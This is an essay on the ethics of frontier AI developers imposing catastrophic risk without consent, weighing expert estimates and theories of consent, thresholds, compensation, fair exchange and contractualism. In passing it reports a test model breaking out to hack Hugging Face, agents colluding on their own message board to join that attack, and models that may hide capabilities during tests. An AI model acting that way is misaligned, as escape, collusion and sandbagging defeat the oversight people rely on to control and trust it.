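# What justification frontier AI developers owe people who bear risks they did not choose

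## The risks, the people who bear them, and the demand for a justification

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some of the people who do this work think it could end in catastrophe, and a few have estimated the probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act in line with human goals and values) at Anthropic, replied on social media to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger also conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Axios printed the post in full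 in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

Almost nobody who would die in such an event has agreed to the risk. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows, and they disagree about what makes it permissible. Their answers include the consent of those exposed, reasons that each of them could accept, a large enough benefit, and a democratic decision. The developers themselves argue that careful builders are better than careless ones.

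### What insiders and outside experts expect

Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, given without a derivation. The BBC, in a report that Slashdot reposted as *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), noted that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones might wipe people out. The worry is about systems that learn to improve themselves. Taken at face value, 10% over ten years comes to a little over 1% a year for every person alive, including people who have never used a chatbot. The figure is high but not far from other researchers' estimates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction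 or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified loss of human control.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a much larger exercise that deals mostly with catastrophes short of extinction. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. The panel covered 24 risks, and each panellist rated only those they knew about. For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. Panellists did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they add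 pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

"Catastrophic" here means any of the following: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. A year of cybercrime could therefore count as catastrophic for its financial losses alone, even if nobody died. With no new safeguards, the panel's average estimated probability of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

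These risks would fall on people in different ways, so the defences a developer could offer differ too. Extinction, or a lasting loss of human control over AI, is a correlated risk, one that strikes everyone exposed or no one. The builders and their families face it along with everybody else, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Small failures of control have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model being tested in an isolated environment had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

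Mass harm through misuse requires a human attacker, such as someone who uses a model to help make a pathogen or malware. Such an attack could kill millions of people and leave billions alive. A developer can reply that the attacker is to blame, though the developer chose to build and release the tool.

AI can cause economic and political upheaval without an accident or deliberate misuse. Systems that work as their makers intended may put people out of work and concentrate power among those who own the best ones. Some people gain a good deal from this, and those who lose out survive and can claim a share of the gains, so compensation can answer at least part of their complaint.

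The panel's categories do not line up perfectly with these burdens, but the nearest matches are as follows.

| Risk the panel rated | Burden | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | Loss of control | about 17% | 9% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | Loss of control or misuse | 21.5% | 12% |
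| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | Upheaval | 18.0% | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Upheaval | over 10% | 11% |

These percentages warrant caution. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The 24 probabilities also cannot be added together, since one disaster might count under several headings. The panel was also a poor sample of the people at risk. Of the 211 members whose region the study lists, 167 came from North America or Europe and two from Africa.

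The numbers therefore reflect how worried informed people are, and the true odds could be several times lower. Even then, people could still demand a justification. Saeri and colleagues observe that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite the guidelines that two US agencies use for dams. A dam's owner would have to explain a risk well below 10% to the town downstream.

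The panel also rated how vulnerable each group is to the risks and how responsible it is for addressing them. On a five-point scale, AI users and "affected stakeholders" (members of the public, consumers, and employees subject to AI decisions) received median vulnerability scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. The affected stakeholders scored 2 to 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5 for responsibility and 3 to 4 for vulnerability. Their vulnerability came mostly from lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Governments, regulators and standards bodies shared the top responsibility scores.

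A gap like this is normal in dangerous industries. In aviation, for example, passengers die in crashes that engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing. Saeri and colleagues add that aviation and medicine bridge the gap with binding standards, enforcement and liability, but that such mechanisms are new or missing for AI. Their scores do not show that developers are acting wrongly, because the study's definition of responsibility combined who causes a problem, who can fix it and who should. The study also did not ask the panel whether the companies may impose the risk at all.

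### If the talk of extinction is an industry story

Some critics reject the framing altogether. Days after Hubinger's post, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk a "highly convenient" way to avoid known harms, such as those from data centres and military uses of AI. Lennard also finds it suspicious that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The linguist Emily Bender had made a similar complaint to the BBC in May, citing environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour, as the Tech Policy Lab reported in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

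In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball criticizes the framing of the debate more than he disputes the odds. Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines, and that the press accepted two Anthropic researchers' claims without asking where those claims came from. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, told BBC television that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the interviewer responded only with astonishment.

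There is evidence against the cruder version of this charge, which is that the warnings are a sales pitch. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or played down extinction risk. The warnings come from the leaders of specialised AI companies, and those founders' private statements suggest that they are sincere.

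But neither Lennard's argument nor Ball's requires anyone to be lying. Lennard treats the executives' real beliefs as irrelevant, and Ball suspects that they have come to believe their own myth. Ball is also right that Hubinger's number has little behind it that an outsider could check. The weak step is inferring that a story is false because it suits the industry. Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the danger, which is hard to explain as salesmanship.

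Even if the sceptics are right about extinction, developers would still have other harms to justify. People who live beside data centres or have lost their jobs to AI did not agree to those harms either. These harms are already happening, so developers cannot defend them by saying they may never occur. The panel's worries about jobs, concentrated power and cyberattacks would also remain, because none of them depends on machines escaping control.

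Even if Hubinger's figure is wrong, the people who believe it would still have to justify what they do while believing it. Similarly, a driver who thinks the brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing and takes passengers out anyway has to justify that choice, even if a mechanic later finds that the brakes work.

### Why a risk needs defending when no harm follows

Most people would agree about the driver, but the verdict is hard to explain because nobody got hurt. Negligence law works out which risks are unjustified, which presupposes that risks need justifying at all. In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek (2012) asked why they should, and concentrated on what he called pure risks, which never turn into injury, fright or disruption.

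Oberdiek's answer is based on autonomy. He follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a person can live autonomously only with a variety of options. Imposing a risk is like laying a trap on a path. The path is no longer safe to take, so the walker has fewer acceptable options, even if they happen to go another way. Oberdiek counts the lost option as a harm, though not a material one.

He also concedes that some risks take nothing away. For example, a trap in a remote forest does not affect the life of someone who lives and works in a city. Without this concession, the theory would imply a right against all risk, which would forbid nearly every ordinary activity (the problem of paralysis).

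Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, uses "Harm View" for theories in which exposing people to a pure risk is wrong, other things being equal, because the risk itself harms them. Some defenders, such as Oberdiek, hold that being at risk is already a setback to a person's interests, while others hold that the risk does harm through its effects on the people exposed.

Anthony Sebok reviewed Oberdiek's paper for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work. He objected that a person's options return to what they were once the danger has passed, so it is difficult to see what autonomy the person lost unless they found out about the danger and suffered distress.

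Sebok's point is strong for a risk that lasts a moment. It is weaker for a risk that people face for a decade, because their options stay narrowed all that time and they can't avoid extinction as they might walk around a trap. The comparison with a trap fits AI awkwardly in another respect, though, because a 10% chance of extinction closes no particular path. People can still train for a career or have children, but with worse odds that any of it will last.

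The philosopher Rahul Kumar offers an explanation that does not depend on lost options. *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (Erman and Möller, 2018) summarises his treatment of a case from Derek Parfit, in which a community chooses an energy policy that raises living standards for the next century but several centuries later leads to a radiation release that kills thousands. Kumar argues that the community wrongs those later people even if the catastrophe never comes, much as people wrong their contemporaries by endangering them for a small gain.

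On this account, the fault lies in how the risk-taker regards the people exposed. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* credits Kumar with the principle that one person wrongs another by not treating them as someone with the standing to be owed a justification. The driver has then wronged the passengers as soon as they set off, whether or not the brakes fail. This explanation seems to fit AI better than the other one, because it applies to people whose daily choices the risk doesn't affect and to people not yet born.

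### Justification, consent and legitimacy

Public arguments about AI risk tend to treat these words as interchangeable. A justification is a set of reasons offered to show that an act is permissible, addressed to people entitled to ask for them. For example, suppose the owner of a ground-floor flat wants to remove a wall that may be holding up the floors above. The owner justifies the work to the neighbours by giving them an engineer's report, explaining why a smaller opening would not do, and saying who will pay if a ceiling cracks.

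If the neighbours understand the plan, are free to refuse it, and agree, they have given informed consent. If the city's building office has the authority to settle such matters, it has legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others, whether or not it decides well.

Consent, a permit and a good report can each exist without the others. Neighbours sometimes consent to a foolish plan, and an office can issue a permit even when everyone on the second floor objects. An owner who has an excellent report but no permit is still not entitled to start work.

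The example of the flat raises the three main questions in the dispute over frontier AI. One is what a justification must contain. An estimate of the chance of collapse is a start, but the neighbours will also want to know what the alternatives were and who gains from the work. In his post, Hubinger gives a probability and frankly admits that the plan is missing, but he gives no reason for going ahead.

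Another question is who must receive the justification. The upstairs neighbours have a claim to it, and their lodger, their small child and whoever buys the flat next year may have one too. For AI, the candidates range from a single regulator to eight billion people and their descendants.

The last question is whether a justification can replace consent. Suppose the report is sound and the permit has been granted, but one neighbour still refuses after hearing everything. Some philosophers think the owner may not go ahead, while others think the owner may if there is a good enough justification to give that neighbour. Frontier developers cannot get consent from everyone alive, so if actual consent is required, they may not impose the risk at all.

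## The view that no one may be put at risk without consent

On the strictest view, frontier developers need permission from everyone they endanger. This view starts from the ordinary belief that people have no right to harm others for their own ends, however good those ends are. If so, it seems that they have no right to risk other people's lives for those ends either. A developer may sincerely expect superintelligence to cure cancer, but on this view it still may not risk the life of someone who has refused, just as a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even when the operation would probably help.

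### The driver who asks first

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) introduces the problem with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the taxi reaches a canal bridge that has started to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Nearly anyone would decline, and the driver would then have to wait.

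Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences between the cases each strengthen the case for restraint. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new model causes a disaster. The stakes are far larger, since eight billion lives are at risk and the possible benefit is much more than five minutes. And the driver at least asks, whereas Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people concerned.

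The difference in stakes is less clear-cut than Häggström suggests, because a passenger who refuses to risk death to save five minutes might accept the same risk to reach a hospital in time. But the driver would still need to ask. GPT-5 came out the same week as Häggström's paper and the world survived it, but its developer still owes an explanation to the people it put at risk, as would a driver who jumped the bridge safely without asking the passenger.

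The closest precedent Häggström gives is the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the possibility and thought it very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project's leaders went ahead with the test anyway, in secret.

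Altman himself once voiced this complaint. In 2016, he told the New Yorker that if he were not in on the work, he would want to know why its builders "get to decide what happens to me" (quoted by the philosopher Émile Torres in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). He was describing a plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board.

Other critics make the charge more bluntly. The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* goes further than the consent view, since it implies that the product shouldn't exist even if everyone had agreed to it. The campaign website *Do not accept* is closer to the consent view. It imitates terms of service, listing what AI companies have "signed you up for", such as accepting that the builders do not understand how their systems work, although visitors have signed nothing.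 Even people who clicked "accept" before using a chatbot were agreeing to rules about a product, and it would be odd to read that as agreement to a chance of extinction.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has said that humanity has become a guinea pig in a large experiment, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). In medical research, participants must first sign a consent form. Radar Digital also notes that Anthropic acknowledges existential risks in a prospectus, the document a company gives to potential buyers of its shares. Investors therefore get a written warning and can choose not to invest, while everyone else shares the danger without having that choice.

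Torres also objects to the ends that the risk serves. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres argues that the founders of AI safety research wanted a future of digital "posthumans" spread across space, and that they considered never building superintelligence a catastrophe in its own right. If that is correct, the public is bearing a risk for a goal that few people share. But this claim is about the field's founders, and many people who work on AI today have more familiar hopes, such as curing diseases. The consent view does not depend on Torres's history being right, since it forbids endangering people without their consent even for good ends.

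### From a right against harm to a right against risk

All these critics assume that people have a right not to be put in danger. The German philosopher Klaus Steigleder (2012) tries to derive this right in *Risk and Rights*. Following Immanuel Kant and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, he holds that each person has a dignity that strictly limits what others may do to them. On this view, nobody may sacrifice one person for others, however many. People therefore have rights to life, health and freedom, which everyone else has a duty to respect.

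Suppose someone exposes a group of adults to a toxin that makes a quarter of them severely ill, and nobody can tell beforehand who will fall ill. The person responsible has a duty not to make any of them ill, and cannot rule out that any particular one is susceptible. Steigleder concludes that the exposure affects the rights of everyone in the group. On this view, a right not to be harmed includes a right not to be put at risk of that harm.

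Steigleder answers the objection that the other three-quarters were never in danger by arguing that an action should be judged by what a reasonable person had to assume at the time. In Steigleder's example, Smith picks up a pistol from a table without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, but Smith still should not have done it. The example also supports Häggström's point about unknown probabilities, because Smith has no estimate of the odds that the pistol is loaded, and this does not excuse him.

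Steigleder's argument avoids a weakness in John Oberdiek's, which held that imposing a risk on people is wrong because it takes options away from them. Steigleder observes that holes dug in a pavement for repairs also close off routes, but pedestrians have no complaint as long as the workers secure the holes and leave a safe way round. The loss of a route therefore matters only because of the danger.

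### The problem of paralysis

Almost everything people do carries some risk to somebody else. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which otherwise defends very strong individual rights. He asked how unlikely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates rights. If no chance is small enough, driving to work or lighting a gas stove wrongs the neighbours unless they have all agreed. Häggström points out that even crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War.

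A right never to be put at risk without consent would undermine itself, because it would forbid the people it protects to act, and rights exist partly to protect freedom of action. Steigleder therefore gives up the unqualified version. He keeps a right against exposure to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons" and adds a limited right to do things that may endanger others. The two rights are not quite equal. The person acting decides what happens while the people exposed can only wait, so in doubtful cases the person acting has to give reasons.

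That leaves the problem of saying which risks are permissible. Philosophers have tried setting a threshold, requiring compensation, and looking for a fair exchange.

### Ignoring small risks

Under a threshold, imposing a risk violates someone's rights only if the probability of harm reaches a certain level. The philosopher Sune Holm has criticised this solution, and Nozick had already seen a serious difficulty with it. People who believe in natural rights say that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum for certain harms, it is hard to see what principle would let them set one for possible harms. Nozick considered a sliding scale, on which the permitted probability falls as the harm gets worse. Someone still has to decide where the scale starts, even if the scale itself seems sensible. The usual reason for a particular cut-off is that it lets ordinary life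 go on, but that is a reason of convenience and has little to do with the right itself.

Even if some cut-off is defensible, Evan Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year would be far above it. A factory that imposed that risk on a town of 10,000 would kill, on average, about 100 residents a year.

A more optimistic developer might put the chance that a new model kills everyone at one in a million, and call this trivial for any given person. Häggström multiplies it by eight billion people and gets an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He does not treat the calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange conclusions in other cases. But it does show that a threshold based only on each person's own chance of dying makes no distinction between exposing one hermit to a risk and exposing the whole species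 to it.

Small risks also add up. Some people will name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter". Suppose the limit were 2% and developers applied it to each new model separately, with every model reaching the limit. The chance of surviving *n* releases would then be 0.98 to the power of *n*, which drops below one half at the 35th release. Several companies releasing new versions would soon reach that number.

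Steigleder describes a similar pattern in car exhaust, which makes people ill when it comes from a great many cars, even though the fumes from any one car have no relevant effect on health. A threshold for AI would have to cover the whole industry over many years, so a company that looked only at its own model could not tell whether the total was under the limit.

A developer would find it hard to measure even its own share of the risk. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström argues that testers can try only a fraction of the situations a model will meet in use, and that a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. He adds that testing requires the company to run the model internally, which is already dangerous if the model is good at manipulating staff. Häggström wants developers to demonstrate that the risk is small before they release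 anything. Until they can, appealing to a threshold is like Smith saying that the pistol was probably empty.

### Paying for the damage

Another proposal allows people to impose risks provided that they make good any resulting damage. This works well for property. In one of Steigleder's examples, Miller drinks coffee while reading a borrowed book. She is careful and will buy the owner a new copy if she spills the coffee anyway, so she needs no special permission. But if the book is a first edition with a dedication to the owner's grandfather, or if she cannot afford to replace it, she should keep the coffee away from it.

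Nozick pointed out that compensation, even where it is possible, does not fully answer the objection. If the law allowed anyone to break a stranger's arm as long as they paid fair compensation, people would live in fear. Even those who were never attacked would suffer this fear, and no attacker would owe them anything for it.

Steigleder adds that the person who took the risk must be the one who pays. An AI developer might be unable to do so even after a disaster far short of extinction. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage could bankrupt the company, leaving victims and taxpayers to cover the losses. Legislators have proposed bills that would make developers liable for what their models do. The threat of a lawsuit may well make companies more careful, but victims would recover very little from a bankrupt one.

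A person who is killed cannot be compensated, although money can still support their family. Compensation for extinction is impossible, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm builds on this limit by defending the principle that one may not risk what cannot be repaired. It would let Miller drink her coffee beside an ordinary book, but it would stop the driver at the bridge. Read literally, it would also forbid all driving, since any driver might kill someone, and the problem of paralysis would return. A defender could apply the principle only to losses that leave nobody to rebuild. Developing frontier AI would still violate it if extinction is a realistic possibility.

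### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes a more promising proposal in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He grants everyone a right against exposure to risk, but allows a person to be exposed if this is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers are the easy case, because each bears some danger from the others and may drive in return. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risk and benefit. For example, someone who never drives may still gain from roads that bring ambulances and food. Explicit consent is not required, but each person must benefit on balance, and a gain for the population on average is not enough.

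Steigleder doubts that reciprocity can justify even driving, because pedestrians and cyclists without cars do not impose the same danger on drivers that drivers impose on them. If reciprocity covers all the risks that people impose on one another, it becomes hard to tell whether those risks balance. He prefers to ask how bad the harm could be and how well the person acting can control it.

He permits some risks in general, because banning them would restrict people's freedom too much. These include the risks of giving colleagues a cold and of damaging replaceable things. They also include deadly risks to individual people, if the person acting can be sufficiently sure of keeping them under control. His example is driving attentively and within the traffic rules, though he admits this example is controversial.

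He forbids other risks unless there is a special reason for them. These risks include serious dangers that the person acting cannot control, harms that money cannot compensate for, and anything that could harm a great many people at once, even if it appears controllable. Frontier AI would need a special reason on the last ground alone, however much its developers trusted their safeguards.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason not to trust them too much. *Do not accept* cites a Reuters report that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, set up their own message board, and that around 700 of them joined the attack.

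Someone can think that control matters without believing in extinction risk. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, does not believe in extinction risk, but he said in September 2026 that if AI companies cannot contain their models, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dellinger, 2026, *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*). He compared the situation to a robotaxi facing a road condition that its engineers have no idea how to handle.

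One of the three kinds of special reason Steigleder accepts is informed consent, given directly and explicitly. A patient who will die without a dangerous operation can validly agree to it, because the surgeon did not cause the illness. But a worker who breathes toxic fumes to feed a family has not entitled the employer to skip easy safety measures, because the employer could have offered better conditions. People who use AI because their employer insists on it are more like the worker, and it would be a mistake to treat their use as agreement to much.

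In an emergency, a very good chance of saving someone may also justify a smaller risk to bystanders. Steigleder confines this to exceptional situations and rules out practices that permanently endanger some people to help others. A company that trains one powerful model after another is engaged in a practice, which would be difficult to defend as an emergency measure.

Steigleder calls the remaining reason "normative inevitability", and it comes close to Hansson's exchange. A society may continue a risky practice if it prevents greater risks that cannot be prevented safely, and if everyone affected ends up with better protection for their rights. For example, the technologies behind reliable food, heating and housing created dangers but prevented worse ones. Society must also act as an insurer and help those for whom things go wrong. Steigleder does not allow anyone to impose risks on some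 people merely to increase other people's opportunities.

Frontier AI could in principle meet a standard like this. If superintelligence would protect everyone from pandemics and cancer, and nothing safer would do the same, even a person who has never used a chatbot might have better prospects if developers took the risk of building it. Of the three routes, this is the only one that does not automatically fail when the risk is both large and irreparable.

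A developer would still have to show that the exchange favours each person, including a healthy 20-year-old farmer in Malawi, who has more years to lose than an 80-year-old cancer patient in California and may wait longer for the new medicines. There is little reciprocity, because the farmer imposes no comparable danger on the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer would also have to rule out safer ways of getting the same benefits. Waiting until somebody has a plan for aligning superintelligence looks safer, unless rivals would press ahead in the meantime. Steigleder's version also relies on a kind of insurance, in which the people a risk spares can help those it strikes, but a correlated risk such as extinction would leave nobody able to help.

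On present evidence, then, the exchange is not fair when the risk is extinction. It could be fair for economic upheaval if a government taxed AI profits and paid people who lost their jobs enough to leave each of them better off.

### A veto or a vote

Somebody also has to apply Hansson's test, and developers are poor judges of whether their own bargain is fair. It would be more respectful to ask the people at risk. Medicine has a well-tried procedure for this, informed consent, but Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that it does not transfer to projects that affect large numbers of people.

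Häggström describes the dilemma of requiring consent from everyone put at risk. A patient's consent means something because the patient can stop the operation by refusing. If everyone whom a railway or a dam might affect had the same power, a single objector could block it, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would stop. Without that power, people may still be informed and heard, but Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

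A strict defender of consent could support a veto over AI but not over railways. Very few projects have carried a suspected risk of killing everyone, and the 1945 bomb test is the clearest example. A veto limited to such projects would leave nearly all engineering unaffected, which greatly weakens the warning that vetoes would block progress. But among eight billion people someone is certain to refuse, and that one refusal would bind everyone who wanted to go ahead, including patients who might die for lack of a cure. The veto therefore amounts to a ban on building the technology. There may be good arguments for a ban, but its supporters should make them openly rather than present the ban as a way of asking permission.

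Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent is a poor fit for engineering on this scale, but he still thinks the companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He argues that they would need it even if no catastrophe followed, because success would itself throw the labour market into turmoil and transform every part of society. Getting it would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters who knew the subject well, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

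A vote would solve the practical problem, since a majority can say yes when unanimity is impossible. But it gives up what made the original view strong, because people on the losing side face the same danger as the winners without having consented. The vote might also exclude most of those at risk. Häggström wants regulation to start in the United States, where the leading companies are, with binding international agreements soon afterwards. Until those agreements existed, American voters would be deciding for the more than nine-tenths of humanity who live elsewhere.

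Collective consent is therefore closer to legitimacy than to a patient's consent. It would move the decision from the developers to an electorate, which has a better claim to make it. Someone who believes that nobody may endanger them without their own agreement would still have no reason to accept the electorate's decision.

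## The view that the risk must be justifiable to each person

A developer can't ask eight billion people for permission, but it can consider whether any of them would have good grounds to refuse. Contractualism, the moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), takes this approach. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To block a railway, for example, an objector would have to show that it would burden them more than doing without it would burden anyone else, rather than simply refuse.

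### Comparing the strongest complaints

For frontier AI, the test compares two principles, one that permits developers to impose the risk and one that forbids it. Under each principle, it considers the largest loss any one person would suffer, relative to how that person would fare under the other. If the largest individual loss is much greater under permission, it is reasonable to reject permission, and imposing the risk is wrong. If it is much greater under prohibition, developers may impose the risk.

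On this view, only personal reasons count. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that these reasons belong to "standpoints". A standpoint covers what anybody in a given position would normally want, such as keeping their limbs or avoiding discrimination. The test therefore doesn't depend on individual tastes or on whether anyone has complained. A developer could apply it without a survey, which makes it practical but also lets the developer understate the complaints people would have.

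The test also never adds complaints together. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of an unconscious man lying on a railway track. A bystander can stop the train, which will make every passenger late, or let it run him over. If small harms added up, some number of late passengers would outweigh the man's life. Scanlon's test compares him with one late passenger at a time, so his complaint is stronger however many passengers there are. One reason for comparing people individually is that each passenger is only a little late, and nobody experiences the combined delay.

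This view is straightforward to apply when everyone knows who will suffer. When they don't, contractualists disagree about whether a complaint should reflect a person's chance of harm or the harm that somebody ends up suffering.

### A million children and three vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick devised the best-known test case, which Rüger (2018) describes and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In this case, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is capacity to produce only one vaccine.

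- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, and one child's luck has no bearing on another's.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors already know from a genetic test.

Frick defends the ex ante version of contractualism, which judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. If full health scores 10, death 0, and life with a paralysed leg 8, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to Ann, one of the children, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and so would every other child's guardian. Even if a child died, the doctors could tell the parents that they had done what was best for that child on the evidence they had. They could not say this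 to the parents of the 1,000 doomed children under Vaccine 3, so Frick prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

The ex post version judges a risk by the harms people end up suffering. Vaccine 2 will kill about 1,000 children, and it is practically certain to kill at least one. That child's complaint about dying will be much stronger than any child's complaint about a paralysed leg. The ex post version therefore favours Vaccine 1, which will leave a million children with one leg paralysed. Scanlon originally held this version but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

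Most people would choose Vaccine 2, and the ex post version also causes trouble outside medicine. Debris from aircraft will sooner or later kill somebody who never flies, and passengers who had to stay at home would lose much less than that person. The ex post version thus seems to forbid aviation, along with most large bridges. *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (Fried 2012) argues more generally that a theory that ignores how many people are affected would end up ruling out all action, which is the problem of paralysis again.

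The ex ante version errs in the other direction. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, borrows a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one landmine. The only person who can clear it is ill in bed and will catch pneumonia by going out. The explosion would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of hitting the mine. Each labourer's complaint is a tenth as strong as the sick person's, so under the ex ante version the sick person may stay in bed, even though someone is certain to be maimed.

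Rüger has a similar case about hostages. A villain has put 26 people in glass boxes and demands a choice. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong boxes, whose occupants will survive with a slight but permanent disfigurement. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box, each hostage has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box (9.62 out of 10, against 9.52), so the ex ante version lets the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the glass is clear.

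Critics also object that the ex ante version would allow a lottery that picks a few people for forced medical experiments, since the resulting medicines might improve everyone's prospects. Frick replies that each stage of a scheme must be justifiable when it happens, and nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling person about to undergo it. This reply deals with the lottery but not the landmine case, because no later stage of that case singles anyone out.

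Frick also argues against the ex post version. If it is right to give Vaccine 2 to a single child, Clara, it is hard to see why giving it to a million children in her position would be wrong. Clara's complaint should not become stronger because other children are taking the vaccine. Sune Holm, who defends the ex post version, suggests distinguishing a wrong decision from a wrong action. A doctor who treats only Clara doesn't know whether she will die, so the decision may be sensible even if the action turns out to wrong her. A doctor who treats a million children knows beforehand that the action will wrong someone. Holm's reply shows that the ex post version is consistent, but it doesn't make it easier to accept leaving a million children with a paralysed leg each.

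Others have looked for a middle way. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, asks how people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on them directly. As Suikkanen describes Lenman's proposal, people judge in retrospect what someone did to them, but by what that person could have known at the time. Suikkanen keeps the ex post version and adds a complaint about having had to live under a serious risk. People who lived through a decade of dangerous AI development unharmed would still have this complaint.

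### Eight billion people at one in a million

Suppose a new technology exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death and gives everyone who survives an extra month of healthy life. Suppose each person has 40 years left to live. Scanlon does not think all complaints come down to well-being, but years of life make the comparison easier to follow.

If the risks are independent, almost exactly 8,000 people will die. If they are fully correlated, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected death toll is 8,000 in both cases.

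On the ex ante version, each person's complaint is an expected loss of a millionth of 40 years, or about 21 minutes. An extra month of life is worth far more than that, so the technology is permissible whether or not the risks are correlated.

The ex post version forbids the technology if the risks are independent but permits it if they are correlated. With independent risks, the technology will kill 8,000 people, who each lose 40 years so that others can gain a month each. With correlated risks, it might kill everybody, but most likely it will kill nobody. For such cases, Curran considers each potential victim's complaint separately and discounts it by the improbability of the disaster. This leaves eight billion complaints worth 21 minutes each, which the test doesn't add together.

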